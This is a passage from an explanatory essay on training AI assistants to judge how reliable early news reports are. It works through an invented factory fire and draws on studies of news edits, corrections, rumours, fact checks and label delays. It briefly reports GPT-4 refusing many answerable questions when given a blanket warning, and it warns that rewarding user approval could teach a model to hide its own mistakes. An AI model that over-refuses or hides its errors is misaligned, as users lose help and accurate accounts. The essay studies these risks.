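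Readers seem to cope better with numbers than with vague warnings, but models choose the numbers badly. Terranova and colleagues compared four signs of confidence on multiple-choice questions. The model's internal probabilities matched its accuracy best, followed by its consistency over repeated answers, its hedge words and, last, the percentages it stated. Models given instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, did better with words and percentages, so training can improve both.

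A model could report its internal confidence perfectly and still not convey how uncertain the count from the fire is. It can be almost certain that officials said twelve, and answer twelve every time it is asked, while the count has a 30% chance of changing because officials know so little in the first hour.

### NewsEdits 2.0 and the cues that a fact will change

Some of that doubt is visible in a report's wording. In *NewsEdits 2.0*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to predict from an article's text alone which of its facts would later change. They started from NewsEdits, a collection of successive versions of news articles.

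The team worked with two journalists and a copy editor to sort edits into 20 types in four groups. Factual edits include corrections, as well as edits that add, remove or update things like events, quotations, documents and eyewitness accounts. Style edits change tone, grammar or emphasis. Narrative edits change background, analysis or anecdotes. The fourth group holds everything else. Eleven people with editing experience labelled about 9,200 pairs of old and new sentences. The team then trained a model on these labels and used it to label the rest of the collection.

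The model labelled only 48 of about 480,000 factual edits as corrections of errors. It may have missed many, because it had few examples to learn from. Human labellers were also told to classify rising death counts as changes to events, whatever the reason for the rise. So when a fact "changes" in this research, the usual reason is that later events made it outdated or reporters added to it, and only occasionally that it was wrong from the start.

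For the prediction test, the models saw only the older version and had to pick out the sentences that would get a factual update. The team scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the changing sentences with few false alarms. GPT-4 scored 15, the best model trained for the task scored 25, and a former journalist scored 41. The journalist saw single sentences without the rest of the article, and given the same input, the trained model scored 21. Predictions were more reliable when the model was most confident. About 74% of the sentences it rated very likely to change did change.

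The team examined 100 sentences to find what distinguished those that changed. Half of the sentences that changed described a recent event, compared with 8% of the others. About 30% described an event still in progress, compared with none of the others, and 28% contained a statistic, compared with 8%. Sentences containing opinion, description or history were more likely to stay the same. The model rated "His trial has not yet started" among the sentences most likely to change. A death toll reported in the first hour has two of the features linked to change, since it is a statistic about a recent event.

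The last experiment tested whether such predictions help a model answer questions. GPT-4 received one outdated sentence, for instance that the White House was on lockdown after a vehicle struck a barrier, and a question, such as whether it was possible to visit now. It could either answer or say that it did not have the most up-to-date information. The table shows how often it declined to answer.

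| What GPT-4 had besides the old sentence | Questions meant to be safe | Possibly outdated | Probably outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A general warning that the sentence might be out of date | 30% | 87% | 99% |
| A predicted chance of change (low, medium or high) | 11% | 74% | 96% |
| The truth about whether the sentence had changed | 12% | 76% | 94% |

GPT-4 declined almost three times as many of the supposedly safe questions with the general warning as with the predictions. With the predictions, it behaved much as it did when it had the truth. This suggests a model does better with an estimate for each claim than with an instruction to be careful about everything.

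The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. GPT-4 had also written the questions, and when it later checked them, it judged that only 56% of the "safe" ones had an answer in the old sentence that the new version didn't contradict. Some of the refusals were therefore right. On those questions, GPT-4 chose correctly between answering and declining 53% of the time with the general warning and 59% with the predictions, a small gain.

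The test also ruled out the kind of answer that would have helped readers most. The instructions told GPT-4 to add nothing to a refusal, so it could not reply that the White House was on lockdown at the time of the report and that the visitor should check again before going. Declining makes sense when the assistant has found nothing relevant, but it can usually pass on an old or doubtful report with a date and a warning.

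### What developers ask for

AI developers' published rules encourage models to admit doubt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. One example it gives of such a mistake is sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify.

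OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new version also drops much of the old guidance on style.

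A general principle like this does not specify how much a model should doubt a first death toll. The over-cautious answer about the fire also expresses uncertainty, so a careless grader could reward it for following the principle.

Calibration can't settle whether to name the arrested man. Even if nine in ten such suspects turned out to be guilty, publishing their names would seriously harm the one who was innocent. On day five a careful assistant might write that police have arrested "a former employee" and leave out the name unless somebody needs it. This is a judgement about harm, so a trainer would have to reward it separately from accuracy.

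### Correcting an earlier answer

If the person who asked about the fire comes back on day two with another question, the assistant should mention that the count has changed, for example: "Yesterday I gave you the officials' figure of twelve deaths. They have lowered it to nine, because three missing workers turned up alive." When police release the suspect in week three, the assistant should report both that he is free and that the evidence has cleared him. If a claim was true when the assistant made it, an update is enough, and an apology would be misleading.

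News organisations have a reason to avoid such admissions. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State group. The story was based on a real one that both the CBC and *The New York Times* had retracted. Participants then saw a second feed that contained, depending on their group, a retraction by the CBC, a message from someone else questioning the story, both, or neither.

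| Second feed | Still thought the claim accurate | Change in trust in the CBC (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 63% | comparison group |
| Somebody else's doubts | 53% | −0.06 |
| The CBC's retraction | 19% | −0.11 |

The retraction improved people's beliefs much more than it reduced their trust in the broadcaster. When people saw both messages, their trust in the CBC fell a little further and their beliefs improved less than with the retraction alone. Dan Gillmor, one of the researchers, had expected corrections to lead audiences to "believe you less but trust you more". In News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma*, Gillmor called the result a disappointing surprise, but still urged journalists to correct promptly, explain in detail what went wrong and try to reach the people who had shared the mistake.

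The outside message had so little effect in the experiment that assistants have a reason to correct themselves rather than leave it to others. An assistant with access to the earlier conversation can also identify who received the wrong figure, which a newspaper rarely can. But the experiment does not show that people would trust an assistant less for correcting itself, because it covered one story from a broadcaster that few participants knew well and measured trust immediately afterwards. A small loss of trust in a source that has just been wrong may also be reasonable.

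The result points to a risk in training. If a company rewards its model for how much users like each reply, and users like corrections slightly less, the model could learn not to mention its mistakes. A reward based on whether the user ends up with the right figure would encourage it to correct them.

The CBC's first report had also stated the claim as a fact. A correction may reduce trust less if the first answer was more tentative. For *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure and that some things were still unknown. Both groups trusted the speaker equally at first. When they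 all learned that the true figure was nearer 40%, trust fell further among those who had read the confident version.

The true figure fell outside the range, so the cautious announcement was also wrong, but it had prepared people for a change. The experiment was a single session about an imaginary vaccine, and it didn't test whether participants would keep using the source afterward.

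## Corrections, revisions and rumours as data

Before an assistant can tell people that about three in ten first death tolls change, somebody has to keep track of how earlier ones turned out. There seems to be no general record of this kind. A trainer would have to assemble one from material that newspapers, researchers and fact-checkers collected for other purposes. For the invented factory fire, that material might look like this:

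| Record | What it might contain | What it might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Correction notice | A newspaper's note that nine people died, not twelve | The same mistake in other papers, which printed no note |
| Revision history | Two versions of one article, the first with "twelve" and the second with "nine" | The reason for the change |
| Rumour collection | Posts about an explosion, with a journalist's later verdict | Rumours that few people shared |
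| Fact check | A verdict on a viral post accusing the former employee | Claims that nobody thought to check |

None of these would contain the cause of the fire, because investigators never found it.

### Correction notices

When a newspaper publishes a correction, it identifies a claim as wrong and usually supplies the right version, which gives trainers a clear label. Large papers publish thousands of corrections. The *Guardian* published 2,604 in the year to March 2015, according to iMediaEthics' *30,000 complaints to Guardian in 12 months, 2,604 corrections*. iMediaEthics also reported that *The New York Times* published about 3,500 in 2011.

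Corrections tend to come quickly if they come at all. *An empirical cross-sectional analysis of the corrections in the New York Times* (Haslam, Harshman and Prasad, 2024) examined 486 articles about COVID-19 with 576 corrections between them. The median delay was one day and the longest was 91 days. A quarter of the corrections concerned a number.

About four in ten corrections dealt with the pandemic itself rather than with details such as the spelling of a name. In more than half of these, the original article had made the situation look worse than it was, and in about a quarter it had made it look better. Haslam and colleagues see this as a sign of bias in the newspaper's reporting. It could also mean that early figures in a crisis tend to be too high, or that readers complain more about exaggeration. The study covers only articles that the newspaper corrected, so it can't show how often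 the newspaper's early figures were right.

### Stories that nobody corrected

Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, studied how many errors newspapers leave uncorrected. Maier's team clipped 3,600 locally written stories from ten American dailies, sent each one to a source in the story with first-hand knowledge of the events, and asked for a list of factual errors. About 69% of the sources replied, and they found 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories, according to Slate, which described the survey in 2007. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories.

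Suppose a trainer had taken the roughly 2,480 stories with a reply and marked each one "true" unless the newspaper had corrected it. The trainer would have marked only 23 stories as flawed, less than 1%, although the sources had found errors in about half. A model rewarded for predicting those labels would do best by being 99% sure that any given story was free of errors, when it should have been about 51% sure.

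A trainer would more likely label single claims than whole stories, which makes the damage harder to see. If each story contained 20 checkable claims (a guess), there would be about 50,000 claims, of which the sources disputed about 5%. Most of the "true" labels would be right. But if each correction fixed one error, the newspapers corrected fewer than 1% of the disputed claims. The labels would make errors look about a hundred times rarer than the sources believed, and the model would learn that printed claims are almost never wrong.

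Maier's survey is about twenty years old, and it assumes that the sources were right. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) cites earlier research in which reporters often insisted that a disputed story was accurate. In the American data it uses, the most common complaints were misquotation (21% of stories) and a wrong headline (15%), and people can reasonably disagree about both. Most of the errors in Maier's survey were also minor, such as a wrong age or job title, and newspapers have more reason to correct a wrong death toll.

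A check that did not depend on sources gives some support for the high error rate. Porlezza and colleagues mention Irish researchers who checked 54 newspaper items themselves in 2009 and found only 25 without errors.

The survey has a more serious limitation for early news. Maier's method mostly measures how faithfully newspapers report what their sources know, so it could miss many cases in which the source was mistaken. The official who announced twelve deaths would presumably find nothing wrong with a story that quoted the figure correctly, even if the figure was wrong. The true failure rate of first reports could therefore be higher or lower than the survey suggests.

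The latest comparable survey appears to be the one Porlezza and colleagues carried out in Switzerland and Italy in 2008. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60% of stories, compared with 48% in a larger American sample. The Italian figure was 52%, but only 15% of the sources there replied.

### Why the number of corrections misleads

Newspapers often don't hear about their mistakes. Maier wrote in Nieman Reports in 2009 that only about one source in ten had told the newspaper about an error. Sources in Maier's survey said they had reported errors in 130 stories, but the papers published only four corrections.

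The number of corrections also depends on how hard an outlet tries to find and correct its errors. Maier reports that after NPR adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. *The New York Times* averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate argues that this rise came from the paper making it easier to complain, by email and a free telephone line, and not from worse reporting. If a trainer measured reliability by corrections per article, the outlets that admit their mistakes most readily would look least reliable.

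Porlezza and colleagues cite a German study which found that about 90% of the news from agencies was correct, but that newspapers repeated the errors in the rest. If an agency corrects its first report of the factory fire, a trainer should apply that correction to every copy of the report, including those in newspapers that never printed the correction.

Correction notices are a good source of claims that turned out to be wrong, but they can't be used to measure how often claims are wrong. A trainer could estimate that rate by paying people to check a random sample of early reports, including ones that nobody has corrected. A sample of 400 death tolls reported in the first hour would be enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share that later changed.

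### Editor's notes, retractions and rulings

Some of the worst failures don't appear among the corrections. *The New York Times* typically uses an editor's note when an article has left readers with a wrong impression or the reporter didn't ask someone for a response, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. These notes can take days or months to appear. Other outlets delete the article without explanation, which the journalist Craig Silverman calls "scrubbing". A trainer who had saved a copy would know that the article was gone but not which of its claims were false.

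A retraction is more informative, but it applies to a whole article, and a trainer needs labels for single claims. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article with quotations that an AI tool had made up, and retracted it two days later (*Editor's Note*, 2026). Other statements in the article may well have been true, and a trainer who marked everything in it as false would mislabel those.

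Press regulators also issue verdicts, but slowly and in small numbers. IPSO, which handles complaints about most British newspapers, received 6,534 complaints and enquiries in 2025 and investigated 555, according to *IPSO Annual Report*. It upheld 53, as its critics Sparkes and Chivers (2026) note in *Untrusted and unaccountable*. A complaint about an 11 February 2025 article on an alleged knife attack in a Scottish pub appears in IPSO's *Committee October Minutes 2025* (2026), eight months after the article. Fifty-three upheld complaints a year are too few to train a model on, though they could help a trainer check labels from other sources.

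### Revision histories

News sites often change an article without publishing a notice. Software can detect this by saving each version and comparing it with the next. NewsEdits, which the previous section mentioned as the basis for research on predicting which facts will change, appears to be the largest public collection of saved article versions.

*NewsEdits* (Spangher, Ren and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.2 million news articles in 4.6 million versions, collected from two services that monitor news sites. The articles come from 22 outlets in three countries and were published in English or French between 2006 and 2021. Outlets known for breaking news, such as the Associated Press, typically updated an article in less than two hours.

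To find changes, a program matches the sentences of each version with those of the next by comparing their words. If two sentences are similar enough, it treats the second as an edited form of the first. It counts unmatched old sentences as deletions and unmatched new ones as additions. It can also match two old sentences to a single new one, since editors sometimes merge sentences. Across the collection, the program counted 26.6 million edited sentences, 10.2 million additions and 5.4 million deletions.

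For the factory fire, the program would match "Officials say twelve people have died" with "Officials say nine people have died". A trainer would then have the original claim, its replacement and the period within which the outlet made the change.

Few edits are that useful. Spangher and colleagues later used a model to label the reasons for edits, and it assigned about 3.5 million labels. About 1.5 million were for changes to background information and 620,000 for changes of tone. Only about 97,000 were for updates to an event, and almost none were for corrections. Another 550,000 marked pairs of sentences that the matching program should not have linked. News articles evidently change mostly because reporters add context and editors polish the writing.

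Disaster stories are more promising, since about 6% of their labelled changes were factual, compared with 2% in stories about the environment. Even so, a trainer or a model would have to read the changed sentences to separate wrong claims from superseded ones.

An unchanged sentence may also be wrong. NewsEdits treats each web address as a separate article. If a newspaper reports the lower toll in a new article on day two, its first article may keep the number twelve forever, leaving no edit for the program to find. Spangher and colleagues also point out that journalists may choose not to revise an article when little depends on it.

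Archives of earlier article versions also carry a legal risk, because outlets may have removed some of the older text for being potentially libellous. If a newspaper deleted a former employee's name after police cleared him, the archive would still contain the name, and a model trained on the first version could learn to repeat it.

### Rumours followed through an event

A trainer who relies on corrections and revisions has to guess what it means when a claim receives neither. PHEME, a research project on rumours, avoided this by asking journalists for a verdict on every rumour in its collection, with "unverified" as one of the options.

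In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015), Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues collected Twitter posts about nine events in 2014 and 2015. Five were large breaking stories, such as the shooting at the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the Germanwings plane crash. The other four were single stories, such as a claim that the singer Prince would give a secret concert in Toronto. Journalists followed the events as they happened and picked out the rumours from widely shared posts. Once people broadly agreed on the facts, the journalists marked each rumour as true, false or unverified, and looked for the post that had settled it.

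The researchers then studied a random sample of 330 threads, each consisting of a post and the replies to it.

| Verdict | Threads | Median time until settled |
|---|---|---|
| True | 159 | About 2 hours |
| False | 68 | More than 14 hours |
| Unverified | 103 | Not settled |

Estimates of how reliable rumours are depend heavily on how a trainer labels the 103 unverified threads. Of the threads with a verdict, 70% were true. Counting the unverified threads as true would raise that share to 79%, while counting them as false would lower it to 48%. A model trained with the unverified threads labelled true would learn to trust rumours much more than one trained on the same posts with those threads labelled false.

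False rumours may take longer to settle because an official can confirm an event in one sentence, whereas ruling it out may require an investigation. A trainer who stopped collecting verdicts after five hours would have them for most of the true rumours but would be missing them for many of the false ones.

The times are rough. Zubiaga and colleagues could find a post that settled the matter for only 129 of the 227 true or false threads. Many threads were about the same rumour, so the times come from only about 41 separate stories. The researchers also set a minimum number of shares for each event, from two for the single stories to as many as 100 for the largest events, so rumours that never spread are missing. The 70% can't be applied to official statements, because the journalists had picked these posts for being doubtful.

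PHEME is especially useful for training a model to be appropriately tentative because the researchers paid 233 people to rate how certain each post sounded and what evidence it gave. A trainer could compare how firmly somebody stated a rumour with how it turned out. News organisations' posts tended to sound certain and to offer evidence, but Zubiaga and colleagues found that they often contained unverified information that gave rise to false rumours. A model that copied the tone of such posts would sound too sure. The ratings are fairly noisy, since individual raters agreed with the majority on certainty only about 60% of the time.

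Another collection, CREDBANK, used paid members of the public instead of journalists. In *Automatically Identifying Fake News in Popular Twitter Threads*, Buntain and Golbeck (2017) report that 30 people rated each of more than 1,000 events for accuracy on a scale from −2 to +2. For over 95% of the events, most raters chose "certainly accurate". A majority judged only one event inaccurate, the supposed death of a college football player who was posting on Twitter at the time.

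To get enough examples of inaccurate events, Buntain and Golbeck gave that label to the 15% with the lowest average ratings. Some of these events scored just under 1.47, well towards the accurate end of the scale, so "inaccurate" often means only that the raters were a little less sure than usual. Models trained on these labels still classified about two thirds of 35 political stories correctly and did better than models trained on PHEME, but 35 stories are too few to show that the labels are sound.

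### Fact checks and their corrections

Fact-checkers already do much of what a resolver has to do. They take a claim, gather evidence and publish a verdict with reasons. Their verdicts can supply labels for the claims they cover, but can't show how often ordinary reports turn out to be wrong, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims they have cause to doubt. A trainer who uses those labels needs to know how often fact-checkers revise their verdicts.

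Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John (2026), in *Beyond compliance*, looked at how the 62 members of a European fact-checking network correct themselves. The members published 490 corrections between January 2024 and mid-October 2025, and 19 of them published none. From a random sample of 299 corrections, the researchers found:

- 18.7% changed the verdict or the method behind it, 57% made smaller factual changes and 21% fixed typing errors or style.
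- 37% appeared within a day of the fact check and 26.1% a week or more after it, in some cases several months.

These percentages are shares of corrections, not of all fact checks. Brautović and colleagues also list how many fact checks and corrections each organisation has published since 2013. These add up to about 156,000 fact checks and 1,555 corrections, or about one correction for every hundred fact checks. If 18.7% of those corrections were substantial, roughly one fact check in 500 had a correction that changed its verdict or basis.

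A trainer who copied every verdict a week after publication would miss the corrections that come later. These are about a quarter of all corrections, but they would affect only about one fact check in 400.

Fact-checkers are probably seriously wrong more often than one time in 500, because that figure counts only the mistakes they admitted. The German organisation Correctiv published 231 corrections for 2,232 fact checks, while Spain's Maldita published three for 10,466. They probably differ in what they count as a correction and how readily they publish one, since it seems unlikely that Maldita is several hundred times more accurate.

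Corrections can also be difficult to turn into labels. Fewer than half of the sampled corrections gave both the mistaken information and the right version, so a trainer would often need a saved copy of the original. Of the 62 organisations, 49 did not clearly separate corrections from updates, so a trainer could easily mistake an outdated claim for a wrong one.

Two 2026 entries in Full Fact's *Corrections Log* would count equally in a tally of corrections, but only the second would matter much to a trainer. In October, the charity changed the date of a politician's comments from "earlier this week" to last week. In September, it corrected its explanation of a video in which no plane hits the World Trade Center's South Tower. Full Fact had first suggested that the camera angle hid the plane, but somebody had edited the plane out. Its conclusion that the video proves nothing stayed the same.

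### Retracted research and corrected laws

Science has a more orderly record than journalism. Retraction Watch, a database of withdrawn research, lists each paper's publication date, retraction date and reason for retraction, according to *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025). A trainer could use the dates to calculate how long each paper went unretracted. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) counted 46,087 retractions from the nine publishers with the most entries, as well as 2,293 "expressions of concern", which warn readers that a paper may be unsound. The database also had 98 reinstatements, so a retraction is not always final.

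*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) reports 10,671 mentions in news outlets of papers that journals later retracted. A trainer could use such stories to teach a model how much to trust reports of a new study, though they cover fewer than 10% of the retracted papers.

A retraction also doesn't prove that a paper's finding was false, since a paper can be retracted for plagiarism and its result may still be true. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) examines the reasons for about 12,700 retractions. Errors or unreliable results were among the reasons in 27% of cases, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%.

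Gracia also collected corrections to European Union laws. These corrections are unusually precise, and for 5,445 of them the official notice gives both the wrong wording and the right one. In the French version of one directive, for example, employers had to keep certain records for "at least one year" when the correct period was two years. But most of the corrections fix slips in a single language version, so a model could not learn from them how much to trust an early report.

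Text collections are useful for showing what happens to a correction after publication. In a collection of EU laws that developers use for training, 95.5% of the errors Gracia could test remained uncorrected. A collection of scientific papers contained about 12,200 that journals had retracted, and 79% of these had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. A model may therefore have learned the withdrawn version long before anyone rewards it for doubting early reports.

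In another test, Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 legal passages side by side and asked which applied. Without further information, the models chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each version was dated and labelled as original or corrected, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time, and the smallest 65%.

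The second version of the test was easy because the label almost revealed the answer. Gracia did not test whether such labels also help in a model's training data, and co-founded a company that develops tools in this area. Still, dates and labels take little space to store, and without them even a large model could not identify which version of a passage was the correction.

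## Labelling claims after the fact

To label claims from old news, a trainer collects reports published before a cutoff date, extracts their claims and writes a question about each one. The model answers without seeing anything published after the cutoff. A separate resolver then judges each claim from later sources, and the trainer sets aside any claims it can't judge. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues labelled 5,620 forecasting questions in nearly the same way, without human annotators. Their questions were about future events, so the method for news adds the step of extracting published claims.

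### The factory fire, step by step

Suppose the first cutoff is 10:00 on the morning of the invented fire. The trainer saves the full text of every article and post available at that moment, not just links, because outlets may edit the pages. Turtel and colleagues worked from an archive of older articles, so they relied on the publication time each outlet reported and left out articles without a clear one.

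A person or a language model then splits the saved text into claims. "Officials said at 9:40 that twelve people had died" becomes "Twelve people had died by 9:40", because nobody will dispute that the officials said it. If thirty websites carry the same statement, it counts as one claim. The trainer should also keep dull claims, such as "The fire was at a factory", so that the assistant doesn't learn to doubt everything.

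Each claim needs a question that a stranger could settle later. The question must specify the moment the claim is about, the evidence that counts and the deadline for a verdict. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about American tariffs on Indian goods. The question is whether the government will announce the suspension or end of the tariffs before March 1, 2026, and the model sees only articles published by January 15.

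For the fire, with a deadline of 90 days, the questions might look like this:

| Claim | Cutoff | Rule for settling it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve people had died by 9:40 | Hour one | True or false according to the final official account of who had died by then | False (day two) |
| An electrical fault caused the fire | Day three | True if investigators confirm it, false if they rule it out, otherwise open | Open |
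| Police are holding a former employee | Day five | True if they were holding him at the cutoff | True, although they later released him |
| The former employee started the fire | Day five | True if a court convicts him, false if police clear him, otherwise open | False (week three) |

Small differences in a question's wording can change the label. If the second question had only asked whether investigators confirmed an electrical fault, the answer would be "no", and a program that didn't distinguish "unconfirmed" from "false" would store that as "false".

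Whoever writes the questions should see only the frozen articles. Someone writing them in week three would be tempted to ask about the death toll because it had changed, and a model could learn that a question about a toll means the toll was wrong. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found this weakness in forecasting tests built from later news. One question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. The wording of the questions in that set revealed so much about the answers that even weak classifiers got over 80% right.

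The model now answers from the frozen articles, and the resolver reads the later ones. Neither has access to the other's output. Turtel and colleagues store each verdict with the date of the earliest source that supports it. A trainer who does the same can calculate how long different kinds of claims take to settle.

Turtel and colleagues discard any question that their resolver can't settle with high confidence. For news, it seems better to keep such claims and mark them as open. An open claim can't be used to reward the model, but somebody may settle it next year. Discarding claims can also distort the labels that remain. If false claims are harder to settle than true ones, a larger share of them will be discarded, and early reports will look more reliable than they were.

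### Making claims from old and new text

Edits to news articles can help trainers find claims. Suppose an article first reports that twelve people died in a fire and later that nine did. The old sentence supports the claim "More than ten people died", and the new one contradicts it. The old sentence contradicts the claim "Fewer than ten people died", and the new one supports it. Each edit therefore gives the trainer two claims and shows which version supports each.

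In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) used Wikipedia edits in this way to build VitaminC, a dataset for training models to check claims against evidence. They started with about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to select about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed most likely to involve a change of fact. Human annotators found such a change in only 35% of them. The rest included edits that replaced "stringent" with "drastic" or swapped the order of two numbers. A fully automatic system would need a good filter to avoid treating rewording as correction.

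Seventy English speakers then wrote the claims, which a language model could probably do now. Schuster and colleagues told them to avoid copying exact figures where possible, so that a model couldn't find the answer just by matching numbers. The collection has nearly 490,000 pairs of claims and evidence, including those based on invented edits.

Training on these pairs made models more responsive to changes in the evidence. When the evidence changed, a model trained on an older collection changed its verdict in 56% of cases, and in 86% once VitaminC was added to its training data. This ability is most useful in a resolver, which has to follow the later evidence even when it has memorized the earlier report. These results don't show that a model can judge how reliable the earlier report is when it has no other evidence.

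Edits also replace both wrong claims and outdated ones. In one VitaminC example, an edit raises the number of Prius cars sold from 4.7 million to about 5.3 million, presumably because Toyota had sold more cars. In another, an editor replaces the statement that spayed animals tend to gain weight with one calling this a superstition. Both edits produce a pair of opposing claims, but only the second shows that the old sentence was wrong. To tell the two cases apart, the resolver has to check whether the old sentence was true on the day it was published.

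A trainer can't use edited sentences alone. Somebody replaced every old sentence in such a collection, so a model trained on it would learn that first reports always change. The trainer has to add claims from sentences that nobody edited, and check those as well.

### When to close a label

If true claims settle faster than false ones, as they did among the Twitter rumours that Zubiaga and colleagues studied, a trainer who collects verdicts too early will overestimate how reliable claims are.

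Suppose that 70 of 100 claims are true and 30 are false, and that the median time to a verdict is two hours for the true claims and 14 for the false ones, roughly as in that study. Suppose also that the delays are exponential, meaning that an open claim's chance of getting a verdict in the next hour is the same however long it has been open. The share of each group with a verdict after *t* hours is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the group's median in hours.

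The number of true claims without a verdict halves every two hours, so after six hours it has fallen from 70 to about 9, and about 61 have a verdict. The number of open false claims takes 14 hours to halve, so about 22 of the 30 false claims are still open and 8 have a verdict. False claims therefore make up about 11% of the 69 claims with a verdict, compared with 30% of all 100 claims.

| Time waited | True claims settled | False claims settled | Share of settled claims that are false |
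|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 35 | 3 | 7% |
| 6 hours | 61 | 8 | 11% |
| 1 day | 70 | 21 | 23% |
| 3 days | 70 | 29 | 29% |
| 1 week | 70 | 30 | 30% |

Marking the 31 claims still open after six hours as true would be worse, because it would lower the apparent share of false claims to 8%. About 72% of those open claims are false, so in this example a claim with no verdict after six hours is more likely false than true.

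The simplest remedy is to wait longer. Three days would be enough here, but real claims vary in how long they take to resolve. Officials may settle a death toll within days, while an accusation may stay open until a trial ends. For each kind of claim, the trainer can use older examples to find the point after which waiting longer hardly changes the share found false.

The trainer also has to apply the same closing time to every claim. Suppose the closing time is a month, but the trainer updates the model every Friday on whatever verdicts have arrived. The newest claims in each batch will be those that were settled quickly, and most of those will be true. Claims less than a month old should stay out of the batch even if they already have a verdict.

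Researchers in online advertising have studied the same problem for years, because a customer may click on an advertisement today and buy the product weeks later. A click without a sale may mean that the customer will never buy or just hasn't yet. Waiting to find out delays updates to the model. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that at Twitter even a five-minute delay in updating a model could badly hurt its performance, since new campaigns appear all the time.

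The reliability of first death tolls probably changes much more slowly, so a model trained on last spring's fires should still be useful this autumn. Replay avoids the wait, but the events can't be too old, or the model may have read about the outcomes in its original training data. If that data ends in January, the closing time is three months and it is now July, the trainer can use claims from about January to April.

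Keeping claims open is a second remedy, but it doesn't remove the bias if the trainer leaves the open ones out. The 11% in the example comes from leaving them out. *MTL-MHOL* (2026), a paper on advertising, makes better use of unfinished cases by dividing the waiting period into windows and recording whether a sale happened in each one. A window counts as a "no" only once all of it has passed, so the model can learn from the early windows while the later ones are still open.

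A trainer could likewise ask whether officials revised a death toll within a day, a week or a month. After one day, the trainer can answer the first question for every toll, so the labelled data doesn't favour tolls that are settled quickly. But the answer shows only whether the toll changed in that time, and a toll that is unchanged after a day may still be wrong.

The third remedy is to model the delay. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) introduced a second model that estimates how long sales take. The estimate helps distinguish clicks that won't lead to a sale from clicks that are too recent to tell. In the example of 100 claims, a trainer who knew the two medians could correct the labels after six hours, when 87.5% of true claims and about 26% of false ones have a verdict. Counting each settled true claim 1.14 times and each settled false claim 3.9 times restores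 the original 70 true and 30 false claims.

The medians are hard to estimate because somebody has to follow earlier claims until nearly all are settled, so the method saves waiting only on later batches. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) shows mathematically that a missing label can itself be informative, but its method assumes that the learner already knows how likely an open case is to turn out either way. Estimating this reliably is an unsolved problem, since the cases that matter are the ones without labels.

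In news, unlike in advertising, true and false verdicts can both arrive late. An epidemic is a closer parallel, because a patient may die or recover weeks after falling ill. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* treated patients with unknown outcomes as unfinished cases and had to estimate the number of unreported recoveries. A trainer similarly has to estimate how many claims turned out to be true without anyone reporting it, because newspapers report that a death toll was wrong but seldom that it was right.

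Some claims never settle. A delay model that assumes every claim eventually gets a verdict will treat a very old open claim as one that somebody is slowly disproving. It would mark "An electrical fault caused the fire" as almost certainly false, even though no investigator had ruled it out.

Delay models have a mixed record even in advertising. Ktena and colleagues found that the 2014 method was the best correction for a simple model on public data, but others beat it for a larger neural network on Twitter's own data. Some correction was clearly worthwhile, since their methods earned 55% more revenue per thousand requests in a live test than treating every click not yet made as a "no". For news, waiting seems the best choice in most cases, because it has little downside and doesn't depend on guesses about the delay.

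### Later facts that reach the model

Even with perfect labels, training can fail if the model has already seen the outcome. Trainers who replay old events often use a search engine's date filter to find what was available at the time, but these filters are unreliable.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested search engines' date filters on 393 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. They asked for pages from before each question opened. Google returned at least one page with a strong hint from a later date for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that revealed the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A language model graded the pages, and its grades matched those of human checkers for about three quarters of a sample of 134.

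Later facts got through in four ways:

- A site had edited the page and kept its original date. A database of missile tests from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- The article was old but the links beside it were new. A 2016 article about North Korea appeared next to a headline about a missile launch in December 2023.
- The date was wrong. A page that was supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
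- The page left something out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

The factory fire example could leak later information in any of these ways. An outlet may have changed "twelve" to "nine" in its article from the first hour without updating the timestamp, and the day-five report of the arrest may now appear beside a headline about the man's release.

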